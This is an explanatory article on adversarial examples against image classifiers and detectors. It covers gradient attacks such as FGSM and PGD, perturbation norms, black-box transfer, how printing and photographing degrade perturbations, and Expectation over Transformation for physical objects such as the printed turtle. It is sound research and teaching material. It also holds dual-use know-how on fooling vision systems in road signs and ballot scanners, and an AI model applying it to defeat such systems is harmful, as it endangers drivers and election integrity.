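# Adversarial images in the physical world, and perturbation measures that match human perception

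## Adversarial images and how their size is measured

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered so that a computer vision model misreads it, while a person still sees what was there before. The alteration can be a faint pattern of noise over a whole photograph or a printed sticker on a road sign. Researchers call any such input, whether image, sound or text, an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation.

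The idea is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known cases to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the phenomenon and showed it in networks that recognise photographs. They altered a few unrelated pictures so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, and the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

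Most later studies edited the pixel values in an image file directly, and called a change small if a simple formula gave it a small size. But an attacker without access to the computer needs an alteration that still works after it has been printed, exposed to the weather and photographed, and the simple formulas don't match human perception well.

### What a vision model outputs

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label for the whole picture. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes, the network usually computes a raw score for each class, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and picks the class with the highest value as the label. The most common test collection, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes.

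*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines object detection as classifying and locating all the objects in an image. The output is a list of boxes, each with a label and usually a confidence score. An attacker may want to give a box the wrong label, remove it, or make one appear where there is no object. Detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers because they examine the same object in many overlapping boxes of different scales and, as NIST notes, the attack has to succeed in several of them at once.

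### Following the gradient

During training, a program scores the model's mistakes with a loss function, whose value is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which is a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the picture instead, with one entry for each colour value. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value slightly would increase the loss.

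Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every value in the image moves up or down by the same amount, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the attacker's budget. In the best-known demonstration, the predicted label changed even though $\varepsilon$ was only 0.007, which in that network's number format corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The formula describes an untargeted attack, in which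 any wrong label counts as success. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are $n$ values and the weights have an average magnitude $m$, shifting each value by $\varepsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with the number of values, even though each shift stays tiny. In their simplest test, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after an attack with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

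The argument is weaker for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response bends more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around a given image. A response with many slight bends can still be nearly linear, so the finding weakens the explanation more than it replaces it. It is much clearer that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero with perturbations whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

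A single large step relies on the gradient at the original picture staying valid all the way to the edge of the budget. Iterated attacks take a small step, compute the gradient afresh and repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made one such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test of a defence:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

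The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, the step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ moves any image outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. If the rule is that no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

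### Four measures of size

Almost all of this work measures a perturbation with an Lp norm, a formula that depends only on the sizes of the individual changes. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ entries,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares, which counts one large change more heavily than many small ones with the same sum. As $p$ grows, the largest change increasingly determines the result, and the L∞ norm is the biggest change to any single value. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, so L0 is instead a count of what has changed. Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than colour values, so a changed pixel adds one to the total regardless of how many of its three colour values change or by how much.

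A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Image files usually store each number as a level from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker shifts every value by 8 levels, the L∞ norm of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 norm is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. If the attacker instead turns a black square of 7 by 7 pixels white and leaves the rest alone, the L∞ norm is 1 and the L2 norm is √147, or about 12.1.

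| Perturbation | L0 (pixels) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8 of 255 levels | 50,176 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A 7×7 black square turned white | 49 | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |

The faint overall shift and the white square are practically the same size in L2, but the square is 32 times larger in L∞ and about a thousand times smaller in L0. A perturbation budget therefore means little unless its author states both the norm and the scale of the pixel values. If the values were left at 0 to 255, the L2 norm of the overall shift would be 3,104.

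Attacks with small L∞ budgets still cause many errors. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models built to resist attack, typically by training them on attacked images (adversarial training). On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, these models label 26 to 64% of attacked images correctly. Their resistance comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 50 to 84% against a reference of 93.58%. Accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. One model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) has an accuracy of 79.1% on clean images, 55.6% under PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

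### What the size limit stands for

If there were no limit on changes to an image, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and count the model's new answer as a success. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by starting from a broader definition, in which an adversarial example is any input on which the model's answer differs from the true label, meaning the label that people would give. An attack program cannot ask people for that label at every step, so researchers use a rule that the program can check. The attacker starts from an image with a known label and stays within $\varepsilon$ of it, and researchers assume that the label still holds. This assumption can fail. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

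Other researchers have defended the same limit for different reasons. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the sensor's precision. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. This is a good reason for a limit below one level, but not for a limit of 8 levels. Larger limits have to rest on a claim about human perception. Mądry and colleagues want the permitted set to capture "perceptual similarity", and they use L∞ to do this, leaving fuller notions of similarity to later research.

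*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two claims about how people perceive a perturbation. A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person cannot detect it even with the original for comparison. It is content-preserving if the picture still clearly shows the same thing, however obvious the change. Indistinguishability is a much stricter requirement, since many changes that preserve the content are easy to see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight.

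They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original and found no compelling case, although an attack that is harder to notice may keep working longer. Their argument concerns security, and someone who studies how machine vision differs from human vision still has good reason to care about changes that people cannot see. Many physical attacks aim for an inconspicuous change, which passers-by can see but do not find suspicious.

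### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradient, as FGSM and PGD require. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to these internals, but NIST describes methods that work by querying the model. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change between queries. If it returns only labels, the attacker can use queries to trace the boundary between one label and another. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

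The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection, and try the result on the target. If it fools the target too, this is called transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early demonstration, using surrogates trained on the targets' answers to 800 queries. The resulting examples fooled models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

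An attack that is stronger on the surrogate is not necessarily stronger on the target. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on a surrogate, ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The figures are the percentage of 1,000 images that each model mislabelled.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
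|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Iterated FGSM, 10 steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

An attack that takes ten careful steps defeats ResNet-50 almost every time, but it does worse than one crude step on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and on ViT, a vision transformer. The likely reason is that the extra steps exploit quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, makes up the loss, so keeping a model's details secret is poor evidence that it is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) covers 3,540 pairings of surrogate and target among 60 detectors, and concludes that a model can be vulnerable to attacks made with one surrogate even if attacks made with another rarely succeed.

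### Editing pixels or changing the scene

FGSM and PGD, as written above, assume that the attacker can put exact numbers into the model's input. This assumption, called the digital threat model, fits someone who uploads a doctored photograph to a website, but not someone who wants to mislead the camera of a passing car. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes this kind of access to a model's input as difficult to get in the real world, but still treats digital attacks as the basis for physical ones.

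Under the physical threat model, the attacker acts before the digital image exists. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2025) counts as physical attacks both changes to an object, such as a sticker on a stop sign, and interference with the camera, such as a transparent film over the lens. In either case, the attacker loses control of individual pixels. The computed perturbation passes through the imaging chain before it reaches the model. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) divides this chain into changing illumination, optics, autofocus, sensor noise and the software that prepares the image for the model.

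Physical attacks also need a different kind of budget. Cameras have trouble capturing faint noise spread over a whole scene, so physical attacks are mostly visible. Many use a patch, a bounded printed region whose colours may change freely. Measured by the norms, a patch is closer to the white square than to the faint overall shift, because it changes few pixels, each by a large amount. The ranking of attacks also differs between the digital and physical settings. In the tests on ballot images in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), attacks limited by L2 and L∞ worked best on the digital files, but after printing and scanning, an attack limited by L1 worked best against three of the four models.

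## What printing and photographing do to a perturbation

An FGSM or PGD perturbation is a fine pattern of small changes, often no more than 16 levels out of 255, that can raise the value of one pixel and lower the next. A physical copy passes through a printer, paper, light, a lens, a sensor and several pieces of software before it reaches a model. None of these stages preserves exact pixel values. Brightening or darkening a whole area leaves the pattern within it largely intact, but blending neighbouring pixels can cancel out their opposite changes.

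### Printer and paper

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a file can contain, so it replaces colours outside its range with ones at the edge of it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where the smallest difference people notice is about 1. Average chroma, or colour strength, fell by about 46%. Two colours that differ in the file can therefore look almost the same on paper.

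A black-and-white laser printer has no grey toner, so it imitates grey with patterns of black dots, which is called dithering. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found that printing and scanning made images of ballot marks darker and noisier. Even without an attack, classifiers that read more than 99% of the digital images correctly fell below 90% accuracy on the printed ones, until the team added a second network to clean up the scans.

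In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) expect smooth art paper to hold more of a fine pattern than rougher paper because it takes ink better, but they give no measurement to support this. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a measurement for printing as a whole, in which an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between three digital patches and the stickers printed from them. This figure counts every difference, however slight, so it shows that exact pixel values are lost but not how much they change.

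### Light, distance and angle

A camera records a higher value wherever a surface reflects more light. *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), lists sunbeams, shadows and weather among the conditions that affect every later step. A uniform change in lighting does little harm to a fine pattern because it raises or lowers neighbouring values together.

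Distance is more destructive. An object of width $L$ at distance $d$ has a width in the image of

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. At twice the distance, the object is half as wide in the image, and each pixel covers a larger piece of the pattern and records roughly its average colour. Shrestha and colleagues worked with a patch two metres wide, made of 256 by 256 coloured squares, in aerial images where one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The patch is then only about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages some 50 squares. Colours that alternate from square to square disappear completely.

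Viewing a print at an angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. A flat print turned 70° away from the camera appears about a third as wide as it does from straight ahead, so detail across its width vanishes sooner.

### Lens, sensor and software

Lenses blur fine patterns more than coarse ones, and the blur varies with the lens design. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) displayed altered pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses. They computed perturbations that succeeded about 90% of the time through one lens and less than 10% of the time through the other. They had optimised for this difference, so an ordinary perturbation may depend much less on the lens.

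The elements of an image sensor cannot tell colours apart, so, as Kühr and colleagues describe, each sits behind a filter that passes only one colour, usually in a repeating square of two green elements, one red and one blue. Software then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates, and the camera can't record a perturbation that changes red, green and blue independently at each pixel without altering it. The sensor also adds noise. The 2025 end-to-end study photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and with one of its three cameras, consecutive pictures differed by 45 levels in L∞, almost three times a budget of 16.

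The camera's image processor usually then removes noise, corrects colours, reduces the number of levels per pixel and compresses the file. To isolate this stage, Phan and colleagues added perturbations directly to raw sensor data and ran the data through four processors, all feeding the same classifier. A perturbation succeeded 93.5% to 98.2% of the time on the processor it was computed for. With a different processor, the classifier misread 14.5% to 40.4% of the pictures, except in one pairing of two similar processors, where it misread 94.3%.

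Finally, software has to find the picture within the photograph, straighten it and resize it to the model's input size. Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, and a slightly misplaced crop shifts the whole pattern relative to the pixel grid. Mahmood and colleagues scanned at 200 dots per inch and printed at 1,200, an exact multiple, to avoid one source of such errors.

### The print-and-photograph experiment of 2016

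Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, were the first to test whether faint perturbations survive this chain. Their target was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier to which they had full access, and they did nothing to help the perturbations survive. They compared three attacks, all with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels:

- FGSM, which takes a single step.
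- The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that moves each value by one level per step.
- The iterative least-likely-class method, which takes the same small steps towards the label that the model considers least probable for the original picture, so that a dog might become an aeroplane.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered and unaltered pictures side by side on an office printer at 600 dots per inch, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet. They photographed the sheets with a handheld Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. A program located the four codes, corrected the perspective and cut out the individual pictures. It discarded any photograph in which it missed a code, and no experiment lost more than 10% of its images this way.

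The researchers ran two trials of 102 images for each combination of attack and budget. In the average case, they picked the images at random. In the prefiltered case, they picked images on which the attack had already worked digitally, with the model at least 80% confident in its answer. The prefiltered case represents an attacker who tests many images on a computer and prints only the best.

Their main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that a transformation $T$ undoes:

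$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)\,C(T(x'_k), y_k)}{\sum_{k} C(x_k, y_k)\,\big(1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big)}$$

$C$ is 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 if it does not. The denominator counts the pictures that the model reads correctly when unaltered and wrongly when altered. The numerator counts how many of these it reads correctly again after $T$, which here means printing, photographing and cropping. These are the results at a budget of 16 levels, in per cent, where only the model's first choice of label counts (top-1):

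| Attack | Correct on altered files | Correct on altered photos | Destruction rate, average | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Least-likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 | 87.5 |

Printing and photographing the images reverses the order of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack left the model with 1% accuracy on the files but was the weakest of the three on the photographs. Photography undid 72.2% of its successes, compared with 12.5% of FGSM's. The FGSM figure rests on roughly 50 pictures, because FGSM had failed on many of the files, but the gap is far too wide to be sampling error.

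Printing and photographing an image also causes errors by itself. In the FGSM trial, the model's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.3% to 79.8% after they were printed and photographed with a phone. The model misclassified 64% of the altered photographs, but about 20 of those 64 percentage points would probably have been errors even without the perturbation. With a budget of only 2 levels, the least-likely-class attack had practically no effect after printing and photographing. The model correctly classified 68.6% of the altered photographs and 71.6% of the unaltered ones.

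By the more lenient top-5 count, in which the model is right if the true label is among its first five choices, photography undid 40% of the FGSM attacks in the average case and 85.1% of the least-likely-class attacks.

### Why the stronger attack was more fragile

FGSM moves every value by the full 16 levels in a single step. The iterated attacks take 20 steps at this budget, and each step depends on the exact values the previous one produced. This produces a finer pattern, in which many values move by less than the limit. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the parts of this pattern are closely adapted to one another, so a small disturbance spoils their combined effect.

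The prefiltered case supports this explanation. Selecting the images that fooled the classifier most confidently in digital form helped FGSM, as expected, but made both iterated attacks do worse after printing. Their high confidence seems to have come from adjustments that printing destroys. The same ordering appeared in the transfer tests on VGG-16, where a ten-step attack computed on ResNet-50 did less well than a single-step one.

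The number of steps accounts for only part of the gap, because the least-likely-class attack also has a harder goal. The basic iterative method is a fairer comparison with FGSM, since both only push the model away from the correct label. Its destruction rate is 40.4%, compared with 12.5% for FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues then applied simpler transformations one at a time, on a computer, to 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Changes of brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80 or 90% of the iterated attacks, but none undid every attack. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and JPEG discards fine detail, so the results fit the idea that mixing or losing detail destroys perturbations, while a uniform shift in level mostly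 leaves them intact.

### Repeats on newer models

Inception v3 is an old classifier, and later tests give less uniform results. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the procedure with ResNet-50 and an iPhone 13 Pro. They found that ordinary PGD still weakened when printed and photographed, but they used only six pictures. Mahmood and colleagues tested more images and replaced the phone with a document scanner, which keeps the page flatter and lights it more evenly. They altered 500 pictures of blank ballot bubbles so that a classifier would read them as filled, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and compared six models before and after printing.

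| Model | Correct on altered files (%) | Correct after printing and scanning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 96.2 |
| Twins (vision transformer) | 0 | 84.4 |
| CaiT (vision transformer) | 0 | 13.6 |

The attack fooled every model every time when the images were digital files, but after printing it ranged from useless to fully effective. The clean-up network may explain part of the protection, since the researchers computed the attack without it. They note that a future attack could take the network into account.

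*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* extended the work to 144,000 printed images, half showing blank bubbles and half showing filled ones. With the same L∞ bound, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% on the digital files to 100% on paper for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but only from 50% to 54% for CaiT. A model's accuracy under digital attack is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy after printing. The type of network is not a reliable predictor either, since the two transformers gave different results.

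The same study found no simple explanation in how faithfully each perturbation printed. The attack that changed a single pixel had the smallest average printing error but was among the least effective. This is weak evidence against such an explanation, because that attack had already failed on nearly all the digital files.

These ballot classifiers are all small by current standards, with at most 57 million parameters, and they take greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels as input. The results are useful for understanding printing, but much less so for large multimodal models or cameras used outdoors.

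### When the camera moves

In the 2016 test, the phone stayed at about one distance and pointed straight at the page. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car sees a road sign from many distances and angles in succession. When they photographed printed adversarial images this way, a network read most of the photographs correctly. They believed that a perturbation works only near a certain scale, and that a car would therefore misread an altered stop sign for only a short stretch of its approach.

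A sign's width in the image changes quickly as the camera approaches. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide is 15 pixels across at 50 metres and 150 at 5 metres. A pattern designed for one size is blurred at smaller sizes and enlarged at larger ones.

Lu and colleagues limited their claim to the attacks of the time and asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they expected adversarial examples to have little practical importance. Later methods produced such examples by computing the perturbation over many viewing conditions at once, an approach called Expectation over Transformation when the conditions are simulated. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports success rates above 80% in field tests of one such method, Robust Physical Perturbations, and describes 3D-printed objects that fool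 classifiers from any angle. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), the attacker had full access to the classifier, and printed traffic signs fooled it in close to 80% of cases, with similar rates at different viewing angles.

Scale still limits perturbations computed from a single view, and to some degree all others, because optimisation cannot restore detail that a distant camera has averaged away. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their aerial decals over many views and within the printer's measured colours. In simulation, 12.1% of attacks with the decals succeeded. None succeeded when the decals were printed at reduced size and stuck to die-cast model vehicles, but the test was too small to rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3%.

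The successful attacks using signs and 3D-printed objects also targeted classifiers, whereas Lu and colleagues wrote about object detection from a moving vehicle. Detectors are harder to fool, and an attack would have to keep working as the sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame.

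## Optimising over viewpoints, lighting and rendering

The attacks in the 2016 printing experiment searched for a perturbation that fools a model on one exact array of pixel values, but the phone's camera then produced a different array. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) presents Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a method that accounts for these differences during the search. The attacker simulates many ways the altered object might appear on camera and looks for one perturbation that works well across them on average.

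### From one image to many views of it

The starting point is a targeted attack on a single image:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Here $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants and $P$ is the probability that the model gives it. In the physical world, the model receives $t(x')$ instead of $x'$, where $t$ is some transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness. The attacker can't know in advance which transformation will occur, but can choose a probability distribution $T$ over plausible ones and maximise the expected result:

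$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

The size limit has also changed and now applies to what the camera would capture, because the distance $d$ compares the altered and original versions after both have gone through the same transformation. This matters most when $x$ is a texture, a flat image that a program wraps around a three-dimensional object, because people look at the object. A change to a part that few views show adds little to the expected distance.

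To see what averaging does, suppose an object will face the camera at one of three equally likely angles, and two perturbations change the target label's score as follows.

| | Angle 1 | Angle 2 | Angle 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | +3 | −2 | −2 | −0.33 |
| Perturbation B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

An attacker who considers only the first angle picks A. EOT picks B, which is weaker at that angle but helps at all three.

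Enforcing the limit on expected distance exactly would require a complicated projection after every step. Athalye and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

They measured $d$ as distance in LAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences. The number $\lambda$ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a smaller perturbation. A penalty doesn't fix the perturbation's size in advance, so the attacker may have to try several values of $\lambda$. They tried four for each pairing of a 3D object and a target label.

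No formula gives the expected value directly, so the program estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of transformations at random from $T$.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image and to the original.
3. Run the model on the transformed images and average the quantity in brackets over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to $x'$, working back through the model and each transformation.
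5. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip its values to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat with newly drawn transformations.

Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the noise largely cancels over many steps. For 3D objects, each batch held 40 views. New views took a lot of computation, so up to 32 of the 40 were reused from the previous batch.

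An attacker could also average over real photographs, as the Robust Physical Perturbations method did with a fixed set taken by hand. Athalye and colleagues object that this requires many photographs for every attack and that it is unclear how to extend it to 3D objects. Simulation provides as many views as the attacker wants, but the result depends on how well the simulation matches reality.

### How gradients reach a texture

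The fourth step works only if the program can differentiate the transformation. This is easy for a flat picture. Each pixel of a rotated, resized or brightened image is a weighted sum of a few original pixels plus a constant, so its derivatives are the weights.

Rendering a 3D object looks much more complicated, but with the pose, camera and light fixed, a simple renderer does the same kind of sum. For every pixel of the image, it works out which point on the object's surface is visible there and which part of the texture covers that point. Repainting the texture changes the colours but leaves this correspondence alone. The rendered image is therefore

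$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where $x$ lists the texture's colour values, the matrix $M$ holds the weights and $b$ is the background. If an image pixel falls midway between two texture elements, its row in $M$ has two entries of 0.5 and zeros everywhere else. The chain rule then gives the gradient of any loss $L$ with respect to the texture:

$$\nabla_x L = M^{\top}\, \nabla_{t(x)} L$$

The model gives a gradient for each image pixel, as in FGSM, and multiplying by the transposed matrix turns these into gradients for the texture elements. In the example, each of the two elements receives half of the pixel's gradient. An element on the far side of the object has only zeros in its column and receives no gradient from this view, so the loop has to render the object from other sides too.

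Standard renderers compute the texture coordinates of each pixel. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output them and recomputed $M$ and $b$ for every pose, so they did not have to differentiate the renderer. The linear form does not cover light that bounces from one painted surface to another, which multiplies two texture colours together, or changes in the object's shape, which alter $M$.

### The printed turtle and baseball

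In all their tests, they had full access to the target network, Inception v3, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had also attacked in 2016. The table lists the conditions they sampled, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Size or camera distance | scale 0.9 to 1.4 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 | distance 2.5 to 3.0 |
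| Sideways or vertical shift | anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background colour, each channel | – | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

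The colour ranges in the last column represent printing errors. The 3D printer's colours varied between prints, so the team treated the error as random instead of measuring it.

For the flat images, they altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, gave each a random target label and tested each under 1,000 newly drawn transformations. The model gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% on the transformed originals to 0.9% on the altered versions. In simulation, they used ten objects, including a barrel, a taxi and a teddy bear, and made a texture for each of 20 target labels per object. They tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses, and the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Success rates varied widely between textures, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points, and some textures did much worse than average.

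They then had two objects printed in colour: a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle, and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each one 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Printed object | Read as the target | Read as something else wrong | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

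Two objects are enough to prove that a printed attack can work, but far too few to estimate how often one would. The percentages also depend on where the photographers stood, because they chose their viewpoints by hand. The farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, a much smaller change in distance than when a car approaches a road sign.

### Why a wider range costs more

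Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation. For example, making an image robust to rotations of up to 30° takes a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. If an attack must succeed under every condition, adding a condition can only rule out perturbations that worked before, so the smallest one that still works is at least as large as the previous smallest. If the goal is average success, a wider range doesn't always require a larger perturbation, because adding easy conditions can raise the average. At the extreme, no perturbation works under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

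In their results, the average distance per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for the 3D objects, about a hundred times more. The flat images and the objects' textures also differ in other ways, so this comparison only roughly illustrates the trade-off.

The colours of a patch can change freely, so making it work over a wider range of conditions lowers its peak success rate rather than requiring a larger perturbation. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, measured this on ResNet-50. They optimised patches for 100 target labels over different ranges of rotation, then tested every patch on 512 images at angles around the full circle. Patches made for a wide range had a lower peak success rate but a higher average, and those made for a narrow range did badly at angles outside it. Patch size had an even larger effect than rotation.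 Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work when small than patches optimised at small sizes were to work when large, and success dropped sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30% of the image.

EOT gives no guarantee outside the sampled range, so an attacker has to decide which conditions to include. Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested this choice in *AdvScene* by inserting patches into 3D reconstructions of real scenes and viewing them from many positions. Without EOT, a patch hardly ever worked away from the view it was made for. Simulating stronger transformations made patches work from more positions, but beyond a certain strength there was no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit across viewing angles came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and JPEG compression had success rates close to zero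 from most positions. Blur and compression undid many of the fine perturbations of 2016, but patches are usually much coarser, which may be why optimising against these effects helped so little here.

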